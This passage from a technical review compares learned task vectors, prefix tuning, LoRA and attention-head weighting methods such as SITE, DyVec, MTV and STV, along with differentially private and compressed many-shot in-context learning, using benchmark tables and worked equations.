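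Petrov and colleagues tested this limitation by training a transformer with one layer and one head to sort digits in ascending order, then trying to adapt it to descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model to sort up, sort down, add one or add two, with nothing in the input to indicate which. A one-position prefix for each task then brought accuracy to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix could even combine two skills, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix failed on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 5, 2, 5, 5 becomes 3, 1, 3, 3.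 On that task, in a four-layer model, a prefix reached 0% while rank-one LoRA with the same number of trained parameters reached 92%, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the failure.

The same kind of algebra gives a limit for an injected vector. Let $H$ be the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights. Ignoring normalisation again, the last token's score for token $j$ in the next layer becomes

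$$(h+\theta)^\top H\, h_j = h^\top H\, h_j + \theta^\top H\, h_j$$

The new term can change which tokens receive the most attention in the next layer, which a prefix can't do in its own layer. But the term does not depend on $h$. For example, the vector could make the last token attend more to emotional words in every review, but the amount it adds to those words' attention scores would not depend on what the last token's state already contains. LoRA can change $H$ itself, which adds a term that depends on both $h$ and $h_j$.

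These limits are strict only within a single layer, because a prefix changes the inputs to the next layer and therefore that layer's attention. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefixes do alter attention substantially in large language models, yet still perform badly. They attribute this instead to the trade-off in $\lambda$ between attention to the prefix and attention to the text. If 100 tokens of text and one prefix position all score about the same, the prefix gets about 1% of the attention. A longer prefix would get more, but would leave less for the text.

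They fix this by moving the trained part outside the softmax and replacing it with a matrix applied to the query. They trained on one example per class and tested two models on three classification tasks. The new version beat ordinary prefix tuning in all six comparisons. On a BIG-Bench task with Llama 2 7B Chat, it scored 71.2%, compared with 21.3% for prefix tuning and 67.4% for LoRA. The matrix is also more flexible than a prefix, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to leaving the softmax. An injected vector is also outside the softmax, so a longer prompt doesn't dilute it at the point where it is inserted.

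### A test at matched budgets

Yang and colleagues compared the learned task vector with prefix tuning and LoRA on SST-2, the film-review dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the number of trained parameters similar by confining both baselines to the first layer. The prefix had two positions, and LoRA was a rank-one update to the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. They inserted the vector into the last token at layer 0.

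| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 4,096 | 85.67% | 0.026 |
| LoRA | 8,192 | 91.63% | 0.032 |
| Learned task vector | 4,096 | 92.89% | 0.024 |

The vector beat LoRA by only 1.26 points. The accuracies are consistent with a test on the 872 labelled reviews in SST-2's validation set, where that lead is 11 reviews, so another training run might reverse the order. Users can also avoid LoRA's slower queries by adding the trained update to $W$ once, after which the model runs at its original speed. All three methods needed about 43.6 gigabytes of memory for training.

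The lead over prefix tuning is 63 reviews, too large to dismiss as noise, but the test puts prefix tuning at a disadvantage because Li and Liang designed the method for every layer, not only the first. In the first layer, attention has not yet brought any of the review into the last token, so that token's query is almost the same for every review. A weight that depends on the query is of little use there, although the prefix can still affect each word of the review separately.

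How the prefix was trained may matter too. Li and Liang found that training a prefix directly was unstable and slightly less accurate, so they generated it from a smaller matrix with a feed-forward network, which they discarded after training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, identify this way of generating the prefix as a key factor in matching full fine-tuning. They argue that it ties the keys and values together, so that training needs fewer examples. Training such a network would exceed a budget of exactly 4,096 trained numbers.

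The result shows that, on one dataset with two possible answers, a single vector can compete with established methods when all of them have very few trained parameters. It leaves open which method is best at the sizes people normally use. In Park and colleagues' wider tests, LoRA had 3.4 million trained parameters, over 400 times as many as here.

### Is a trained vector still in-context learning?

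By the usual definition, using a learned task vector is not in-context learning, because the vector can be trained and used without the model ever reading a demonstration. It is trained by gradient descent on labelled answers, which makes it a small fine-tune. It closely resembles BitFit, a method that trains only the bias vectors a model already adds to its activations. Yang and colleagues present the vector as a competitive form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Park and colleagues likewise group directly trained vectors, such as LIVE's, with prompt tuning and separate them from vectors recorded from few-shot prompts. On this view, the fair comparison is with LoRA trained on the same few hundred answers, and it is not surprising that the vector beats an eight-shot prompt.

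A trained vector can also be viewed as a probe of what the model can be made to do. In the capitals task, Yang and colleagues train on some countries and test on others. If Peru is not among the training countries, training can't have stored "Lima" in the vector. The frozen model must supply the capital, and the vector only gets the model to output it. Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes as probes too, because if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs.

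Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, support this reading with small models that predict coin flips. They trained the models on coins with random biases, then looked for prompts that would adapt them to new targets. Six trained virtual tokens were enough for optimal predictions of a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. When each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%, no prompt achieved optimal predictions, but changing the weights did. They argue that a prompt works by steering the adaptation the model learned in pretraining. It can narrow the model's predictions to one familiar task, but it generally can't make them optimal for a mixture of two.

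However, they also found that trained virtual tokens could make untrained networks predict well, so the tokens' success does not prove that the model already had the skill. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prefixes to test what GPT-2 encodes about language, found a milder form of this problem. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the prefix did barely better than always giving the most common label, but still far better than chance. The prefix had apparently learned the most common label from the training data. The same control would suit task vectors, since any accuracy a vector reaches on a random model can't come from pretraining.

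A learned vector may also bring out something narrower than a skill. SNLI and RTE both involve judging whether one text follows from another, and Yang and colleagues' versions use the same two labels. A vector trained on SNLI scored 46.2% on RTE, slightly worse than guessing between the labels, and at most 1.3% on five other tasks. The vector seems to have carried over the labels but not the ability to judge the texts.

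Even a convincing probe would not show that demonstrations work the same way. Yang and colleagues found that, on SST-2, their vector moved hidden states towards those of a few-shot prompt on three measures, including how well the states separate "positive" from "negative", but any method that makes the model answer correctly would probably do the same. Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence, that LIVE's vectors shift hidden states much as real demonstrations do, but they had trained those vectors partly to imitate the few-shot output.

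## Which attention heads carry the task, and how should they be weighted?

Training a vector on answers does not show which parts of the model perform the task when the prompt contains demonstrations. Todd and colleagues point to ten attention heads in GPT-J, from which they build the function vector. Three later methods also use recorded attention outputs, but learn through training how much of each output to inject, or where.

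### What single-head scores miss

To score a head, Todd and colleagues restore its output on a corrupted prompt while the other heads run as before. The score therefore depends on what the other heads contribute. Suppose a wrong answer leads "Lima" by 6 in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and three heads would each add 3 to the logit of "Lima". If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Lima" is 0.2% with no head restored, 4.7% with one, 50% with two and 95% with all three. Each head scores only 4.5 points by itself and could easily miss the top ten, even though restoring all three adds 95 points.

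Heads can also work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models four-shot prompts that labeled pairs of numbers A or B by a hidden rule. Among the heads that responded to the demonstrations' labels, "writers" supported the correct answer and "cancellers" suppressed it. On one task, removing the six cancellers from Pythia 410M raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Removing the eight writers weakened the model's preference for the correct label by about as much as removing the cancellers strengthened it. Removing all 14 left the average preference unchanged, so an experimenter who tested only the whole group might conclude that these heads have no effect.

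Wang's results give some support to single-head scores, because the roles came from tests on individual heads and correctly predicted what each group would do on new prompts. But the roles could change with the task, and one group of cancellers supported the correct answer on antonyms. Because Todd and colleagues average the scores over tasks, the function vector may include a head that helps with most tasks but hurts the one at hand.

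The choice of heads also depends on the scoring rule. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by causal effect, and separately by how well their outputs represent the same concept across prompt formats. The top 20 heads in each ranking hardly overlapped. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) restored heads on zero-shot prompts instead of corrupted prompts. Its best heads in GPT-J were in the middle to late layers, whereas Todd and colleagues found theirs mostly in the early-middle layers, though the tasks also differed.

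### Weighting each head's output

The function vector gives each chosen head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero. Saglam and colleagues train the weights instead, and build a separate vector for each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell^t = \sum_{j} \omega_{\ell,j}\,\bar a_{\ell,j}$$

As before, $\bar a_{\ell,j}$ is the mean output of head $j$ over prompts for task $t$. The model adds each layer's vector to the hidden state at that layer. This vector leaves out heads from earlier layers because the hidden state already contains their outputs. The weights $\omega$ start out random. They can take any value, so a negative weight can counteract a canceller.

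GPT-J needs 448 weights, one per attention head. For language tasks, Saglam and colleagues train the weights on prompts with shuffled answers, so the vectors must supply the rule that the demonstrations no longer show. The loss is the same as for the learned task vector. All the heads' vectors are active during training, so each weight adjusts to what the other heads contribute.

They tested GPT-J on 15 tasks, using zero-shot prompts and five-shot prompts with shuffled answers. The average accuracies were:

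| What the experimenter adds | Zero-shot | Shuffled five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2% | 42.5% |
| Function vector | 24.5% | 53.3% |
| Hendel and colleagues' vector | 26.3% | 53.4% |
| ICV | 31.1% | 55.2% |
| Weighted heads | 41.2% | 65.6% |

The weighted heads came first in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was picking out place names zero-shot, where they scored 27.3% and the function vector scored 37.9%.

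The weights may not explain all of the gain over the function vector, because the method also injects at every layer. The ICV, which came second, does this too. Training used 10,000 samples per task and about 120,000 steps, far more than any of the extracted vectors needed.

Saglam and colleagues also tested numerical regression, using small GPT-2 models that predict a function's value from examples in the prompt. The models for linear functions had trained on prompts of up to 41 examples, and their predictions got worse on longer ones. Fitting the 96 head weights on 56-example prompts kept the error low at greater lengths. The function vector improved predictions somewhat, the ICV made them worse, and LoRA did not notably improve them despite training about 196,000 parameters.

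They conclude that the weighted vectors encode the task and do not merely fine-tune the model. However, the long prompts still contain the examples, so the vectors might only correct for the unfamiliar positions while the model continues to infer the function from the prompt. Either explanation would predict that weights fitted on 101-example prompts bring the final hidden states closer to those from 41-example prompts, as they did for linear functions, where the divergence fell from 1.10 to 0.30.

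### Learning where to inject

*Beyond Demonstrations* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DyVec, a method that learns which pieces of the recorded activations to inject. It starts from a few labelled examples, say eight. The model runs once with each example as the query and the other seven as demonstrations, and DyVec averages the last token's attention output over the eight runs. In Llama 2 7B, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer.

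DyVec then cuts each layer's average into equal segments. With 32 segments, each has 128 numbers, the same as one head's output. But DyVec records the activations after the layer has combined its heads' outputs, so every head contributes to each segment.

DyVec then chooses among the 1,024 segments by trial and error, using a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE. Every segment starts with a probability $p$ of 0.5. Each trial switches segments on or off at random, measures the loss on the same eight examples, and updates every probability:

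$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,\frac{m-p}{p(1-p)}\,R$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the segment was on and 0 if it was off, $R$ is minus the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the loss is 1 when a segment is on and 3 when it is off. A trial with the segment on lowers $p$ by $2\eta$ and a trial with it off raises $p$ by $6\eta$, so $p$ rises by $2\eta$ on average. The signal is noisy because all 1,024 segments share one loss.

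Finally, DyVec keeps the segments with the highest probabilities. It either adds them to the model's own outputs or replaces those outputs with them, and it can scale the segments up by a fixed factor. The experimenter picks the setting with the lowest loss on the examples.

Cai and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on six classification tasks. All methods used the same labelled examples.

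| Labelled examples | Few-shot prompt | LoRA | DyVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 56.1% | 46.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 65.0% | 52.7% | 65.1% |

DyVec's advantage over few-shot prompting disappears at 16 examples, and part of its advantage with fewer examples comes from very weak few-shot scores. With eight examples, few-shot prompting of Llama 2 7B Chat scored 24.0% at detecting sarcastic news headlines, although guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. DyVec scored 49.0%, so it probably taught the model to use the labels without improving its judgement. Without that task, DyVec's lead on this model falls from 4.8 points to 0.7. The two methods often tied on word tasks, but few-shot prompting was much better at antonyms with the same model and eight examples (69.1% against 49.8%).

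DyVec usually worked better with smaller segments. On three of the tasks, Qwen2 7B averaged 43.5% with one segment per layer, 64.8% with as many segments as heads, and 68.3% with twice as many. The segments evidently don't need to correspond to heads, since average accuracy fell by only one to three points on each model when Cai and colleagues used the separate head outputs instead of equally large segments of the combined output.

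### One weight between 0 and 1 per head

A function vector sums the outputs of heads from several layers, but the sum is injected into a single layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested this against injecting each stored output at its own head in Gemma 2 2B. Separate injection averaged 0.570, compared with 0.442 for the sum.

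SITE, the method of Park and colleagues, injects at every head separately. They run the model on 50 ten-shot prompts and average each head's output at the last token to get a stored task activation $t$. On a zero-shot prompt, the model blends this with the head's current output $o$:

$$o \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,t$$

Each attention head has a selection weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the head runs as usual, and at 1 the stored activation replaces its output entirely. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 weights.

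Suppose that a head's output has only two numbers, with $o = (0.2, 1.0)$ and $t = (0.8, -0.2)$. All weights start at 0.5, which gives

$$0.5\,(0.2,\ 1.0) + 0.5\,(0.8,\ -0.2) = (0.5,\ 0.4)$$

Raising $\alpha$ moves the output in the direction $t - o = (0.6, -1.2)$. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is $(-0.5, 0.1)$, the slope along this direction is

$$0.6 \times (-0.5) + (-1.2) \times 0.1 = -0.42$$

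The slope is negative, so a higher $\alpha$ would lower the loss, and training raises it. At 0.75, the output would be (0.65, 0.10).

Training repeats this for 400 steps, using the correct answers to zero-shot prompts. Unlike DyVec, it computes a separate slope for each head at every step, rather than using one noisy training signal for a thousand heads. Each slope also depends on the current settings of the other heads. For example, if two heads supply the same signal and the first already provides enough of it, the second head's slope pushes it less strongly toward switching on.

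At inference, the injection happens only once, at the last token of the prompt. Park and colleagues say that 30 to 50 labelled examples are usually enough. SITE averaged 90.0% on the 57 function-vector tasks, and 89.7% when the stored activations were recorded from one ten-shot prompt instead of 50.

### Patching the selected heads

Most of the trained weights are close to 0 or 1, and about half of the heads have weights above 0.5. To test the selection, Park and colleagues replaced the outputs of one half with the stored activations and left the other half unchanged.

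| Benchmark | Zero-shot | High-weight heads replaced | Low-weight heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 function-vector tasks | 9.9% | 88.9% | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 0.0% | 46.9% | 0.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.0% | 37.8% | 7.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 16.4% | 55.7% | 13.7% |

The stored activations for both halves came from the same prompts, so the difference must come from where they are inserted. Replacing the low-weight heads' activations generally hurt performance, perhaps because it overwrote what those heads would have contributed about the query.

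Park and colleagues then took the selection from one task and used it with the stored activations of another:

| Task | Own selection | Best other selection | Worst selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one adjective among five words | 94.3% | 96.7% (adjective among three) | 3.3% (verb among three) |
| Find the alphabetically first of five words | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |
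| Give a word's last letter in lower case | 94.7% | 93.6% (last letter as a capital) | 0.0% (organisation names) |
| English to French | 81.2% | 80.7% (to German) | 34.0% (musician to instrument) |
| English to German | 68.2% | 71.4% (to French) | 23.6% (previous item) |
| English to Spanish | 82.9% | 84.4% (to French) | 39.1% (musician to instrument) |

The three translation tasks can share a selection of heads with almost no loss. The French selection did slightly better on the German and Spanish tasks than their own selections did. A common set of heads seems to suit translation, while the stored activations determine the language. The pattern also held in three larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, all three translation selections scored between 85% and 87% on English to French.

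The result on the adjective task is more surprising. With the heads selected for finding verbs, the model scored 3.3%, below the 20% expected from picking one of the five words at random. It may have been choosing verbs, even though the stored activations came from prompts about adjectives. If so, the choice of heads itself carries part of the task.

### What a learned selection proves about a head

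In another experiment that supports this suspicion, Park and colleagues replaced every stored activation with a random vector and trained only the 1,024 weights. The model still reached 82.9% accuracy on the function-vector tasks, beating ten-shot prompting and achieving about 91% of SITE's gain over zero-shot prompting. Training can apparently find a useful combination of random directions, and it can also suppress unhelpful heads by overwriting their outputs. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the selected heads carry the task when the model reads demonstrations. Using the stored activations instead of random vectors raised accuracy by another 7 points here and by 4 to 8 points on the other benchmarks.

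Other selections of heads also work. Park and colleagues trained weights for a third of the layers at a time and got 81.5% with the first third, 84.9% with the middle third and 44.4% with the last. The first two groups share no heads, yet each beat ten-shot prompting. A head may therefore be left out of a selection simply because the other heads were enough.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with a related method in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiply each head's own output by a trained gate between 0 and 1, with no stored activations. If a head has no effect on the task, nothing in training pushes its gate down, so a value near 1 does not show that the head matters. They therefore fit the gates twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. A head supports the task if its gate stays near 1 despite the pressure towards 0, and interferes with the task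 if its gate stays near 0 despite the pressure towards 1. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant.

Even with this safeguard, results varied between runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads supported a set of syntax tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each able to do the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

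SITE applies no such pressure. Its optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradients, so the weight of a head that hardly matters can change about as fast as the weight of one that matters a lot. Over 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.2, noise alone might push some weights most of the way to 0 or 1. The near-even split between high and low weights therefore doesn't mean that half of the heads carry the task. The patching tests show that the high-weight heads are, as a group, good places to inject the stored activations. Establishing an individual head's role would require testing it against several backgrounds and checking that repeated training runs select it.

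A head's weight also doesn't show *how* the head helps. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates heads that move the hidden state towards the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", from heads that favour the correct one. Both kinds could get high weights, because a zero-shot model often answers with neither label. The paper tells them apart by comparing the direction of each head's output with the directions that raise each label's probability. It also ranks induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. On average, the strongest tenth of these were at about the top 20% of all heads for promoting the set of labels, but only at about the top 50% for favouring the correct one.

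## Can hundreds of examples be compressed into vectors?

Most task vectors come from prompts with about ten demonstrations. More demonstrations often help, but a prompt has a length limit, and images use it up quickly. Qwen-VL, an open model for images and text, accepts 8,192 tokens and uses 256 for each image, so 32 images would leave no room for text. Long text prompts also take a lot of compute. Woo and colleagues fit corrections to each layer, and a query that uses these corrections takes little more compute than a zero-shot prompt, even when the corrections come from long prompts.

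*Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra et al., 2024) avoids the context-length limit by spreading the examples over many short prompts and keeping only an average of the activations.

### Multimodal Task Vectors

Huang and colleagues' method, Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV), starts with many prompts, each containing a few random examples and a query. It then averages each attention head's output at the last token over these prompts, as in the function vector method. For questions about images, they used 100 prompts with four examples each, so the average draws on 400 examples, although the model processes only four in any one prompt.

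MTV then chooses which heads receive their averages. A model with 1,024 heads has too many combinations to try them all, so MTV learns a probability for each head with REINFORCE, the trial-and-error method that DyVec later applied to segments. For each of 100 further labelled examples, MTV draws 32 random selections of heads, inserts the averages there, and measures the loss on the first token of the answer. This takes 3,200 forward passes but no backpropagation through the model. MTV then draws the final selection at random from the learned probabilities, and the model answers new queries with those heads' outputs replaced by the averages.

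Huang and colleagues tested four open models on OKVQA and on VizWiz, a set of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about.

| Model | VizWiz, zero-shot | VizWiz, eight-shot | VizWiz, MTV | OKVQA, zero-shot | OKVQA, eight-shot | OKVQA, MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 35.2% | 44.3% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 62.0% |
| Idefics2 8B | 31.3% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
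| VILA 1.5 8B | 28.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% | 32.8% | 36.5% | 40.6% |
| MANTIS 8B | 36.3% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

On VizWiz, MTV beat eight-shot prompting with all four models. On OKVQA, it led by less than a percentage point with three of them. The function vector barely helped Qwen-VL on VizWiz, scoring 36.4%.

Eight examples are a modest baseline, though. Qwen-VL scored 46.9% on VizWiz with 16 examples in the prompt and 49.8% with 25, the most that fitted on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor. Both scores beat the 45.6% from MTV's main setting. MTV scored higher than both when Huang and colleagues recorded the averages from longer prompts, reaching 56.4% with 100 prompts of 25 examples each.

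MTV also helped models tell apart two species of flower or bird, with one example of each left in the prompt. Qwen-VL rose from 55.0% to 78.1% on flowers and from 56.5% to 80.0% on birds, even though the vectors were built from other species. The other three models already scored at least 82% and gained between one and six points. Qwen-VL started near chance, so the vector probably enabled it to make the comparison, which the other models could already do.

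### Choosing heads by how much they change

Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, found that repeated runs of MTV's search select different heads, and that some of the selected heads hardly affect the answer. Their method, STV, looks instead for heads whose output changes most when the prompt contains examples. It runs $T$ queries $q_t$ with and without context and averages the size of the change in the output $z_l$ of each head $l$:

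$$\bar\Delta_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert z_l(\text{examples}, q_t) - z_l(q_t)\big\rVert$$

The heads with the largest $\bar\Delta_l$ receive the vectors. Finding these heads takes two runs per query and no trial and error. On VizWiz, this method cut the search time from 6,000 seconds to 88. However, a large change doesn't mean that a head helps, because a head that responds strongly to the examples by suppressing the correct answer, like the cancellers Wang found, would also score well.

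STV also changes what goes into each head. It sorts each head's recorded outputs into clusters, 16 in the main experiments, and uses REINFORCE to choose one cluster centre per head. If half of a head's outputs lay near (1, 0) and half near (0, 1), averaging them instead would give (0.5, 0.5), which resembles neither group. Each head still ends up with a single fixed vector for all queries, so STV discards the other kinds of activation.

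| Dataset | Qwen-VL, MTV | Qwen-VL, STV | Idefics2, MTV | Idefics2, STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 45.6% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| OKVQA | 60.5% | 61.9% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Textures | 76.5% | 80.5% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Flowers | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Birds | 80.0% | 82.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 73.6% | 76.8% |

(The paper prints slightly different averages for three of the four columns. These follow from the individual scores.)

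Much of the improvement comes from VizWiz, where inserting vectors at the most sensitive heads brought Qwen-VL's accuracy to 49.2% and choosing among clusters added another 9.1 points. The choice of vectors therefore seems to matter more to STV than the choice of heads, at least on this dataset. Accuracy fell sharply when Ma and colleagues used more than 300 heads.

Better examples can improve MTV by nearly as much. When Huang and colleagues chose a representative set of examples instead of a random one, MTV's score on VizWiz rose from 45.6% to 58.1%. The same kind of selection raised STV's score to 61.9%.

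Differences between the baselines also make STV look stronger on OKVQA. Ma and colleagues report 54.6% for Qwen-VL with four examples in the prompt, while Huang and colleagues report 62.0%, about the same as STV. On VizWiz, STV clearly beats the best prompting result of 49.8%. (Ma and colleagues label that result 32-shot, but 33 images would exceed Qwen-VL's token limit, and Huang and colleagues give the same figure for 25 examples.)

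### A private version

An average over examples can still reveal something about them, which matters if they are medical images or tax forms. Someone who can query the model might work out whether a particular person's record was included. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) limits this risk by adding noise to MTV's averages.

Differential privacy compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. For any set of outcomes $O$, a randomised procedure $M$ must satisfy

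$$P(M(D)\in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D')\in O) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, one record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, plus a small allowance $\delta$, which is 1 in 100,000 here.

Ngong and colleagues split the private data into 100 chunks that share no examples. For questions about images, each chunk has one query and eight demonstrations. They shorten each chunk's activations to a length of at most 1 in every layer, average over the chunks, and add random noise to the result. By their calculation, changing one example moves the average by at most

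$$\frac{\sqrt{32}\times 1}{100} \approx 0.057$$

across the model's 32 layers, and this bound determines how much noise they need. (If the change reversed the chunk's vector, the average would move by twice as much, so the guarantee may be weaker than stated.) They add the noise only once, and the model can then answer any number of queries at no further cost to privacy. To select heads, they use either public data or a second noisy procedure on the private data.

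With $\varepsilon = 1$ and public data for selecting heads, Qwen-VL scored 50.4% on VizWiz, compared with 54.6% for MTV without privacy. The model scores about 35% without any vector, so the private version keeps about 78% of MTV's gain. Ngong and colleagues report that it retains 92% of MTV's performance, which is the ratio of the two scores.

This gain probably doesn't come from the private examples. At these settings, the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of about 0.2. A layer's heads together output 4,096 numbers, so the noise in each layer has a length of about $0.2 \times \sqrt{4096} \approx 13$, while the averaged activations have a length of at most 1. If the experiments followed the stated settings, the injected vectors were almost entirely noise.

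Park and colleagues trained head weights for random vectors and found that noise can still be useful when labelled examples are used to choose where to put it. The private method also selects its heads after adding the noise, so its selection could make the noise useful too. This would help explain why the private version scored 96.2% on flowers and ordinary MTV only 76.8%. Ngong and colleagues attribute that result mainly to a weak baseline, and suggest more generally that shortening the activations removes outliers and that noise can make a model more robust. Repeating the test with pure noise would show how much the private examples contribute.

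### Many short prompts or one long prompt?

Averaging activations over 100 four-shot prompts differs from using one 400-shot prompt, because the model can compare each example only with earlier ones in the same prompt. Adding more four-shot prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the average four-shot activation. The random error of that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 100 prompts leave a tenth of the error of one prompt, and 400 leave a twentieth.

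A vector recorded from one prompt can work about as well as one averaged over many. With MTV, VILA scored 57.4% on VizWiz and 40.0% on OKVQA when the vector came from a single four-shot prompt, compared with 55.2% and 40.6% when it came from 100 prompts. The difference between one prompt and 50 was similarly small for SITE, the head-weighting method of Park and colleagues. With four examples in the prompt and no vector, VILA scored only 39.3% and 35.6%. The single-prompt vector's advantage over prompting can't come from averaging hundreds of examples, and more likely comes from the labelled examples that MTV uses to select heads.

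The MANTIS results also suggest this. Four examples in the prompt lowered its VizWiz accuracy from 36.3% to 26.4%, but vectors recorded from four-shot prompts raised it to 51.0%. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) argues that injection can only relocate a computation the model already performs, so a model that can't use demonstrations should yield a useless vector. If so, the gain in MANTIS must have come mainly from the choice of heads.

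The length of the recorded prompts sometimes matters more than their number. Qwen-VL scored 48.3% on VizWiz when 800 examples were split into 200 four-shot prompts, and 50.4% when they were split into 100 eight-shot prompts. Increasing the number of 25-shot prompts from 100 to 200 lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 51.4%.

Park and colleagues tested prompt length on four text tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. They raised the number of examples per prompt from 0 to 100, both for ordinary prompting and for the prompts from which SITE records its activations. Ordinary prompting caught up with SITE at 100 examples on identifying news topics and finding the names of organisations. Even 100 examples helped it little on the other two tasks, which were picking the middle word of five and picking the alphabetically last. SITE improved on the alphabetical task when its activations came from longer prompts, so some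 tasks seem to need more examples in one prompt to produce a good vector.

Only one of these experiments compares a vector built from hundreds of examples with a single prompt that contains as many. On English-to-Spanish translation with Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 65.2% with ten examples in the prompt, 68.5% with 400, and 76.7% with MTV. On antonyms, the figures were 56.0%, 57.6% and 61.7%. MTV's higher accuracy does not show that it captures what the long prompt does, because a vector that reproduced the long prompt's effect would score about 68.5% on translation. MTV also does not always beat prompting. Park and colleagues found that it scored 73.2% on 57 text tasks, against 76.8% for ten-shot prompting.

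These methods may be limited because averaging leaves some of a vector's capacity unused, rather than because vectors are too small. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) trained single vectors to perform several tasks, with the prompt giving only the task's number and the input. It concludes that one activation can hold considerably more than one task, though the exact limit is unknown.

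### Keeping many vectors in each layer

Compressing the long prompt itself can preserve more of what the model learns by comparing examples. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) does this with MemCom, which reduces thousands of prompt tokens to hundreds of memory tokens.

The compressor contains two copies of the language model. One copy reads the whole prompt. The other processes the memory tokens, which at every layer $l$ collect information from the first copy through an added attention head:

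$$O^{l} = \text{Attention}(\text{queries from } M^{l},\ \text{keys and values from } S^{l})$$

Here $M^l$ contains the memory tokens' states and $S^l$ contains the prompt's states. The deployed model keeps its original weights and attends to $O^l$ at each layer instead of the prompt.

At its strongest compression on Mistral 7B, MemCom keeps 768 vectors per layer, each with 4,096 numbers. MTV keeps at most one vector of that size per layer and inserts the same one for every query. With MemCom, when a query is about a lost bank card, the model can direct most of its attention to the memory tokens that hold similar examples.

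Khatri and colleagues compressed 6,000-token prompts and tested Mistral 7B on five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels. They compared MemCom with using fewer examples and with a strengthened version of ICAE, an older compressor. ICAE turns the prompt into input tokens instead of separate vectors for each layer. With the full prompt, Mistral 7B averaged 85.6% accuracy.

| Tokens kept | Fewer examples | Compressed into input tokens | MemCom |
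|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.4% | 79.9% | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | 76.5% | 80.7% |
| 768 | 69.6% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

With 768 tokens, MemCom lost less than 5 points of accuracy relative to the full prompt, while using fewer examples lost 16. The difference was largest on Banking77, which has 77 types of customer request. About 28 of its examples fit into 768 tokens, so most types have no example. Accuracy on Banking77 was 54.1% with fewer examples, 75.4% with MemCom and 83.5% with the full prompt.

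The results for the smaller Gemma 2 2B were less consistent. On HWU64, a set of requests to a voice assistant, compressing 3,000 tokens to about 1,000 gave 53.8%, while using fewer examples gave 65.0%.

These experiments do not include a task vector, so they can't show how much accuracy the extra vectors add. The two approaches also need very different training and data. MemCom's full training used about 160 billion tokens of ordinary text, but the trained compressor needs no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. MTV needs no such training, but it has to use labelled examples to search for heads. Heads found for one task can sometimes be reused for a similar one.

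*Task-Aware Structured Memory for Dynamic Multi-modal In-Context Learning* (2026) combines the two ideas. It uses a task vector to decide which tokens of a long image-and-text prompt to keep, and it merges less important ones into groups. This cuts memory use by up to 80% while keeping accuracy close to that of the full prompt.

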